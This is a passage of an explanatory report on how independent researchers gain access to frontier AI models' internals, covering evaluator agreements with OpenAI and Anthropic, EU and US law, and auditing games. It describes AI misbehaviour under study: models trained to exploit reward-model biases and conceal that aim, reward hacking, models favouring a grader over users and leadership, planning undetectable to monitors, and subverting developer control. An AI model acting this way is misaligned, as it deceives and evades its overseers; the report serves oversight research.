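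This work needed the training pairs, the checkpoints from before and after training, and the recipe that connected them. Reading every activation in a closed model wouldn't have been enough, and neither would an ordinary open-weight release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that most such releases leave out the training data and the software used for training. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

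| What a researcher can study | Fully open model, such as Olmo 3 | Typical open-weight model | Closed model, as a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checkpoints from during training | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Training data | Yes | Rarely | No |
| A company's filters and monitoring | No | No | Only their visible effects |

Researchers must therefore choose between openness and capability. Olmo 3 lets them trace a behaviour to its source, but neither Raschka nor Epoch AI names an Olmo model among the open-weight leaders.

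More openness can't remove the limit in the last row of the table. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. These include whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model and what staff do when they see something worrying. Some of the worst failures could also happen before release, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor. Studying Olmo or Kimi can help researchers understand how a model might do this, but not whether a particular company would notice.

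### Whether findings carry over

The hardest question for this view is whether findings from open models also hold for closed ones. None of the studies described so far tests an interpretability result from an open model on a closed one, and no outsider could do so without the company's cooperation.

A probe trained on one model can't simply be reused on another, because it is fitted to the first model's activations. The second model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, or the same direction may represent something else. The training method or the general conclusion may carry over, but checking either requires repeating the work inside the second model.

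The evidence on whether open-weight models are enough is indirect. Attacks developed using gradients from open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the models shared some weaknesses, though the attacks may have worked through different internal mechanisms. Evaluation awareness allows a closer comparison, because researchers have found internal signs of it in both Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Mythos Preview. But the Llama probes could not have predicted how Mythos Preview's behaviour would change when Anthropic suppressed those signs. A steering experiment on an open model might or might not have predicted that change.

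Outsiders can reduce the uncertainty about whether a result holds for closed models, without anyone's permission, by repeating it on open models of different sizes from different developers. If a method for detecting lies works on Llama, Olmo and Kimi, and works no worse on the larger models, it will probably work on Claude too. That inference is much weaker for behaviour that may come from one company's own training methods, such as how a model acts when there are signs that it is being tested. Open-weight models are therefore enough for developing methods and for studying how language models work in general, but not for establishing whether a particular closed model is safe.

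In *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, Necula (2026) suggests a way to connect independent research to frontier models. AI companies would routinely report what they find when they apply methods from that research to their own models, or check those models for phenomena that outsiders have described. Researchers would learn which lines of work hold up on frontier models, without the companies having to release their weights. Necula, who is new to the field, thinks a relatively small effort by the companies could have an immense effect.

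Tools such as NNsight could reduce the effort further. An intervention graph completely describes an experiment, so a company could adapt one to its own model, run it and return only the saved values. Bau hoped that NDIF's standards would eventually support audits of closed models on securely hosted hardware.

The proposal's weakness is that the company would choose which methods to try and which results to report. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the method might have failed on the closed model or the company's staff might have applied it badly. Researchers could reduce both problems by publishing their code and expected result in advance, if the company agreed to report the outcome either way. They would still have to trust the company's account unless it let them run the experiment themselves.

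## The view that developers should decide who gets in

In the autumn of 2026, two companies began letting outsiders work on their systems from the inside, and both chose whom to admit. OpenAI has defended such arrangements as an alternative to public oversight. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI says that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting independent organisations.

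The companies' first argument is that access threatens security, because a visitor might copy the weights or take training methods that rivals would pay for. The company would bear much of this loss, so it has good reason to check people carefully. But if thieves used a stolen model for cyberattacks, the victims would mostly be other people. This risk justifies strict vetting, though not necessarily by the developer. A government could do the vetting, as it does for people who handle state secrets.

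Developers also know things that nobody can work out from a model alone. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager about blaming human-feedback training that a model had never had. The researcher could have avoided the mistake by asking someone at the company. OpenAI offers its embedded evaluators source code, technical documentation and discussions with the engineers responsible, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. But engineers have time to talk to a few dozen visitors at most.

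The companies' best argument is that they can show a few trusted people far more than they could show everyone. A scheme open to every qualified academic has to be safe even for the least trustworthy person it admits, while a company that has worked with the same six people for years can take bigger risks with them. In earlier work, for example, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how models change during *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and a grader scores its attempts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over users' instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. No customer could have done this work, because it required access to models partway through training. The result is also unflattering to OpenAI, so the partners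 a company picks don't always produce findings in its favour.

Voluntary access can also start quickly. Mowshowitz, who criticises OpenAI's agreements at length, still welcomes them because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". The weakness is that a company can give less access than it promised, even though it can also give more than any law would require. Autumn 2026 provided a test, because two companies made much the same promise within days of each other.

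### From pledges to agreements

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", which means controlling how fast the most capable AI advances. The planned first step was to embed evaluators in the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged "employee-like access" on September 12.

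Evaluators answered with conditions. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published an open letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its demands:

- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors.
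- They should be able to reach the board and other governing bodies.
- They should be free to publish their results, with protection from retaliation.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

The first demand is close to Apollo Research's idea of access parity, but extends it from models to the whole workplace. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also said his company supported embedded evaluators.

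Four days later, OpenAI promised to let outsiders assess its models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). A companion document set out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two terms the document uses. A *safety claim* is a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test, and it should name the risks, conditions and assumptions it covers. A *safety case* combines such claims to argue that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must specify the remaining risk.

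OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound, whether its teams met the conditions in them, and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wants assessors to use grey-box access to test whether its safeguards can be bypassed. The company gets time to fix problems before the assessors publish, and it may ask for redactions.

Apollo Research agreed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. But it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about frontier development.

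This design, based on testing companies' claims, suits evaluators better than it suits independent researchers, who often have no such claim to check and so would have no grounds for access.

Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. On October 15, about a month after the pledge, six METR staff began work there with what Anthropic calls employee-like access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes this as access to internal systems for safety reviews.

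In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had acted within the working norms of the time, but acknowledge that other versions of events were circulating. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. The three warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. If they are right, a company can reduce outsiders' access without changing any agreement, because much of what evaluators learn comes from employees who feel free to talk.

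OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the agreements plausibly meet those commitments but fall well short of employee-level access and look like a retreat from it.

### The terms compared

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that investigates how AI models behave, detailed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement. The table compares these terms with those of the other agreements. A dash marks terms not covered here.

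| Agreement | Length and staff | What the company opens | Activations or weights | Payment, staff approval, redaction and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October 15; six people | "Employee-like access" | Depends on what that phrase covers | — |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months; six people | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems | Not on OpenAI's list | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
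| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Internals are the subject of the work | — |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not on OpenAI's list; METR samples outputs from checkpoints | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety case documents | Not on Transluce's list | OpenAI covers compute and devices but pays no fee; it approves staff and may request redactions; disputes can go to executives and a board committee |

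Each of these agreements gives evaluators time or freedom they rarely had before. Apollo Research has four months, while the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which will examine the monitors, after an earlier exercise in which METR tried to find the monitors' weaknesses.

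Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI runs after a model's main training to detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score without doing the intended task. It can also run some of its own tests on the same models and compare the results. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

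The limits on publication are more serious. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that an internal model cheats on OpenAI's tests while the released version doesn't, its full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would read only about the released model.

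METR's spring exercise with four companies was less strict than a flat ban on publishing results from tests of internal models. METR drew on its tests of such models in a public report, after each company had approved the non-public information it contained. A flat ban also applies to the models the public knows least about, which may be the most capable.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (*attestation*) or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned an internal tool that OpenAI's monitors don't cover, for example, Apollo Research could look for records that show the gap or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This restriction helps keep employees' mistakes from being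 published as findings. It also makes information from employees the hardest kind to use in public, although asking them is the easiest way to learn about a company from the inside.

OpenAI's disputes process has similar strengths and weaknesses. Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent of OpenAI's management, but it is still part of OpenAI, and no outside body can overrule it. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

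### Who gets to study the internals

The table's fourth column is the most important for interpretability. Of OpenAI's four agreements, only Goodfire's clearly provides access to activations. The others may include some access. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which would include probes on a generous reading. But the published lists cover checkpoints, data, transcripts and monitoring records, and researchers can use all of those without reading activations.

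This could weaken Apollo Research's own assessment. It plans to test four claims: that training didn't give OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The last claim is hard to test from text alone. Apollo Research can check whether OpenAI's monitors notice a model planning in its chain of thought. But Anthropic's work on unverbalised awareness suggests a model might plan without writing anything down, in which case the evidence is in the activations. Apollo Research itself had listed intermediate activations among the minimum that evaluators need.

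Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use its own software to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for the results and will use them to make safety improvements.

Goodfire could study a frontier model at OpenAI much as it studied Olmo 3, possibly while the company can still change the training. That could improve safety more than an academic paper published a year later. But anyone can repeat the Olmo study, because Ai2 published the data and the checkpoints. Other researchers will have to take Goodfire's published findings about OpenAI's models largely on trust, and they won't know how those findings were selected for publication.

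Mowshowitz says that the agreement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to keep working outside any one developer. Even so, a firm that OpenAI considered buying, and that works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, is doing a different job from an auditor. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Goodfire will judge whether OpenAI's models are safe.

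METR's agreement with Anthropic might also give it access to model internals. Anthropic's staff can probe and steer its models, so "employee-like" access could let METR do the same, and even repeat the steering experiment on Mythos Preview. But many employees at an AI company never work with activations, so an evaluator with a typical employee's access might still be unable to run a probe. METR's strengths also lie in testing what models can do and how companies monitor them. METR's reports will show what "employee-like" access meant in practice.

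Google and Meta have given outside researchers less access. Both took part in METR's spring exercise and shared a wide range of non-public information, but the exercise didn't involve reading activations.

In a pilot in August 2026, Anthropic also let three outside teams put questions to about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations themselves. The teams were studying how people use the model, so they did not need its internals. But a company could offer activations in the same way, by running researchers' questions on the data and returning only the answers, much as NNsight does with experiments. It could then give access to far more people than it could host in its offices.

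This probably hasn't happened yet more because companies have little to gain from it than because it is technically difficult. An evaluator who confirms a safety claim gives a company something to show regulators and customers, and an interpretability team that debugs a training run improves the company's product. An academic with an unrelated question offers neither benefit, yet has to pass the same security checks. If developers choose, they are likely to admit people who are useful to them, and the autumn's agreements are consistent with that. Those people may do excellent work, but a researcher whose question matters only to the public has no obvious way to get access.

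### The dispute over Apollo Research's access

Less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Apollo Research complained publicly. According to Faisal, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

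The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because Meinke was describing the full scope of the assessment and Chen was describing the initial access. OpenAI's announcement had divided the work into two stages, and Apollo Research plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Chen could therefore mean that Apollo Research will start with narrow access and get more later. In that case, the main question is whether OpenAI has committed to providing the additional access.

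But narrow access is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI announced for even the first stage. It promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Words such as "selected" and "relevant" are open to interpretation, and OpenAI decides what they mean. Access to one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether other stages did, and it would reveal almost nothing about how models have behaved during internal use.

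Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, reached a similar conclusion. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". It also said the access was less than OpenAI had announced, and that the announcement already fell short of Altman's pledge. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, defended the company's record in general terms, telling Axios that it had "walked the walk" on safety.

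Apollo Research took part in OpenAI's safety pilot even though it had already said that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That is understandable, since some access is better than none and a pilot may lead to more, but evaluators in this position are bargaining with a company that can wait. Transluce made a similar choice and expects a follow-up in early 2027 with "broader and deeper" access, though the two sides haven't settled the details.

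Outside researchers' main leverage is publicity. Apollo Research regards the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, readers of its first report might have assumed that it had seen everything on OpenAI's list, and they wouldn't have known to discount its conclusions. But if the talks fail, Apollo Research can report how little it saw or withdraw, and either way OpenAI will have kept control of the evidence.

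## The view that access should be a legal right

Supporters of a legal right to access argue that access isn't oversight if the company can withdraw it, since a company has most reason to do so when there is a problem to find. In its dispute with OpenAI, Apollo Research could complain, keep negotiating or leave. If it had had a legal right to the access it needed, it could also have asked a regulator or a court to enforce it.

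Supporters of a legal right also want someone other than the company to decide which researchers get access. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, studied the access schemes of six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found that developers controlled who got access, which let them favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Developers could also suspend the accounts of researchers who were testing a model's safety, and few had an adequate appeals process.

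If a law required an annual audit but let each company choose its auditor, a company couldn't avoid being audited, but it could still look for a lenient auditor.

### The dispute over publication

Companies can also control what outsiders publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

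The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar the evaluators from working at two companies at once. If that ban had applied to whole organisations, METR could not have made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Both companies told Reuters that their position was less strict than this. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

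Anthropic's policy may reduce mistakes by newcomers, but it also makes an evaluator's freedom to publish depend on their relationship with the company. An evaluator who has earned that freedom has a reason not to risk the relationship.

Disputes over redaction are hard to settle by goodwill, because the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For instance, a training method that accidentally rewards deception may be both a trade secret and the main finding. Under the autumn's agreements, the company makes the final decision in such cases. OpenAI had even more power in the Hugging Face investigation, where, as Goyal and colleagues note, it could redact any non-public information from the report. A law could give someone other than the company the final decision on redactions.

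### Who would choose the outsiders

A right for vetted researchers would help independent researchers most. A public authority would check a researcher's independence, security arrangements and proposed experiment, then order the company to make the experiment possible. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach to data held by very large online platforms, which now include ChatGPT. Under a similar right for frontier models, a university team might apply to repeat Anthropic's steering experiment on Mythos Preview, and Anthropic couldn't refuse just because it disliked the research question. But officials would have to judge whether the experiment needed access to activations and what information might leak, and few of them have the expertise to do so.

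*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accredited auditors instead. They would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. Depending on the audit, they could see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The paper grades audits by four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions:

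- At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they take even less on trust. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

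Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to please them. The paper therefore recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing. It also proposes a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. These rules would make lenient auditors harder to find, but they wouldn't help an academic whose question has nothing to do with the company's claims. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that could expect work under such a system.

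A government institute could instead host the models itself. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers above a computing-power threshold would have to submit their models before selling them. A public institute has no model to sell and could let outside researchers work in its secure facilities, but it would have its own priorities. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that CAISI, the US testing body, largely studies national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A researcher interested in privacy might find it no easier to get access from a government host than from a company.

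Harrington and Vermeulen address seven of their eight recommendations to industry. In the eighth, they ask policymakers to create a programme of structured access in which a body independent of the companies would mediate between them and researchers. They also warn against leaving all external research to one organisation, such as a government institute, because that would create a bottleneck and narrow the range of expertise.

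Such a programme would have to define "researcher". EU law generally defines one as someone at a university or another organisation whose main goal is research, conducted either not for profit or with a public-interest mission. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that this may exclude people whose organisations also do advocacy, which is common among those who study AI's effects on society. A looser definition would admit more of them but make vetting harder.

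### What EU law provides

The European Commission already has the strongest legal power to look inside a frontier model. Under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can proceed in stages:

1. Under Article 91, it asks a developer for documents and information. A developer that doesn't respond, or whose answer is incomplete or misleading, faces a fine.
2. If the answer isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
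3. It can demand access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers must comply with requests for access or face fines. Article 92 of the EU AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.

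The source code mentioned in the Act would be of limited use to researchers, because the code that runs a language model reveals little about what the model has learned, which is in the weights. A draft of the detailed rules was much more specific. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that access could include weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify. An evaluator with all of that could use probes, activation patching and steering. The final rules took effect on August 10. They cover the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

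Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, an academic could take part in an evaluation as one of the European Commission's experts. Members of the scientific panel should be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission pays them for the work it requests. But the Commission decides when to evaluate a model and what to ask, so an academic can't use Article 92 to start a project. The experts work on the Commission's behalf, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets they see, so they can't publish whatever they find.

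The EU's Code of Practice is more specific than the Act about the access an evaluator might need. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under Appendix 3.4, people who test a model for systemic risks should have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, plus the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get computing power and engineering support.

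Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators, whom companies should use as well as their own staff. A company does not need external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company chooses the evaluators and first judges what access is "appropriate", and the Code gives an evaluator who disagrees no right to demand activations.

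Another part of the Code asks companies to give some independent evaluators free access to models after release, under published selection criteria, and not to retaliate against those who publish their findings responsibly. This comes closest to a scheme for independent researchers, but the listed access covers chains of thought and less restricted versions of the model, not activations.

### What US law provides

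American states have mostly required companies to describe their own safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to give any evaluator access. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

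Massachusetts has considered going further. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a state bill that would require independent tests every six months and public reports on the results. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses. This may improve the military's own checks, but it doesn't give outside researchers access to those models.

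The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan lists no later action.

The bill would create two kinds of outside check. One is an annual audit of whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, required for any with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

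Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, licensed by the Department of Commerce. This organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough, including for models used only internally. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

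Auditors and verifiers would have access to "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for their work. A verifier could argue that "systems" includes activations, but a company could answer that its test results are enough. The drafters could have been more specific, since they define "model weight" in the parts of the bill on theft and cybersecurity. The access clauses also don't mention computing power, which a verifier would need to run experiments on a large model.

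The bill handles redaction better than the autumn's agreements do. A company would have to publish the verifier's report within 30 days and justify each redaction. If the government or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, a Commerce official could read the full report and rule on the redaction. But neither the verifier nor a member of the public could request such a ruling. The bill also exempts reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

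Independent researchers might gain access to a frontier model, but only as subcontractors. A verifier could assign part of an assessment to an organisation with special expertise, such as a university interpretability group. The group would work on the verifier's question under the verifier's confidentiality rules.

If Congress passed the bill, states would find it harder to give researchers more access. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, auditing and incident reporting. The clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A new state law giving researchers the right to audit a model for catastrophic risks would probably conflict with this clause.

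### Governments without a right of access

Neither the UK's AISI nor the US's CAISI has a general legal right to test frontier models. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to Tech Policy Press.

Such arrangements can be fragile, as AISI found in September 2026. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined early that month to submit its latest model for testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI still had access to at least one frontier model, since the results it published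 in December covered GPT-6 Astra, but it had no legal means of insisting on the others. A British right of access would have forced the companies to choose between two governments, which may be one reason to prefer international agreements.

The US government's own reviews are voluntary too. The Next Web reports that a planned 90-day mandatory review became a 30-day voluntary one. The administration then told companies that it wouldn't publish the framework for these reviews, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Outside researchers therefore can't check what the government looks for or repeat its tests. Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

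| Arrangement and status in December 2026 | Does it reach internals? | Who may use it? | May findings be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92: in force | Probably; the draft rules named weights | The Commission and experts it appoints | Experts have no right to publish, and confidentiality rules apply |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | Yes, "as appropriate", for testing under Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Company staff and evaluators the company chooses | Protection from retaliation for some evaluators of released models |
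| California's SB 53: in force | No | No outside researcher | The company publishes its own reports and may redact them |
| New York's RAISE Act: from January 2027 | No | No outside researcher | The company publishes its own safety documents and may redact them |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026: law | No right for outsiders | The Pentagon, for models it uses | No right to publish |
| FRONTIER Act: in committee | Possibly, as "systems" | Auditors, licensed verifiers and their subcontractors | Yes, in a redacted report |
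| UK and US institutes: voluntary | Only if the company agrees | Institute staff | Depends on the agreement |

None of these arrangements gives independent researchers a right to access a model's internals. Lawmakers have focused on whether companies manage serious risks, and auditors and regulators can assess this without giving anyone else access. But auditors and regulators are likely to look for risks that someone has already identified. So far, the law has provided for checking companies' claims but not for finding new risks. Harrington and Vermeulen describe outside researchers as "pathfinders" as well as informal auditors because they can do both.

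### Objections to a legal right

Companies' most obvious objection concerns trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* replies that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. The comparison works well for AI auditors but less well for academics, who make their careers by publishing what they learn. A vetted-researcher scheme would therefore need someone outside the company to settle disputes over redaction quickly enough that results aren't obsolete when published.

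Security is a stronger objection, because a right open to many people would also be open to some the company has good reason to distrust. But the right could let researchers run experiments without holding the weights, and the company could return only approved results. The breadth of the right should depend on how much sensitive information those results would leak, which is a technical question.

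Companies can also use security rules to obstruct research. The FRONTIER Act would let them restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on company premises. For licensed verifiers, it would also require that restrictions be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and that reports describe any serious limits on access. A law for researchers would need at least those protections, or a company could grant access with so many restrictions that the work would be impossible.

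The cost would depend on the experiment, but even training a probe, which takes little computing power, would require help from the company's engineers. The FRONTIER Act applies its most expensive duties only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and those companies could easily afford a few outside experiments. A law granting the right could also limit each company's costs by capping the computing power and engineers' time it must provide each year.

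The hardest problem may be the government's capacity, which OpenAI has already questioned. Licensing private auditors would leave officials with less technical work, but they would still have to tell good auditors from bad ones. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its licensing rules, although *Frontier AI Auditing* says the two highest levels of assurance are not yet possible. A scheme for researchers would demand even more of officials, because each application could involve a new method and a new security risk.

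That is a reason to start small, perhaps with ten projects a year that use well-understood methods on one model from each major developer. Officials could learn to judge applications before they had to handle many. Even a scheme of that size would give independent researchers a way to ask for access that the company can't simply refuse, which none of the laws in the table provides.

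## What internal access adds in controlled tests

A right to study a model's internals is worth having only if investigators can use them to find things that simpler methods would miss. Real audits can't test this, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. Researchers therefore run *auditing games*, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

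### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic gave four teams a model with a secret aim. When developers train a language model, they often use a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much people would like each response. Reward models make systematic errors. Anthropic trained its model to exploit such errors and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it, with some changes, on Llama 3.3 70B:

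1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. It then learned to act on these biases. Anthropic used example responses and reinforcement learning, while the replication used preference training that favoured whichever response exploited more biases. Both left five biases out of this stage. The replicated model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.
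3. Another AI tried to make the model admit its aim, and further training favoured responses that gave nothing away.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had only API access, whereas a successful team had the weights and the training data, as Goyal and colleagues note.

One team's failure is weak evidence that outputs alone weren't enough. Anthropic also found that the model leaked information under unusual prompts. It revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it had to write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when it had to continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. Neither method requires access to internals, but both require more control over the prompt than a chat window gives. In the replication, both rates fell almost to zero.

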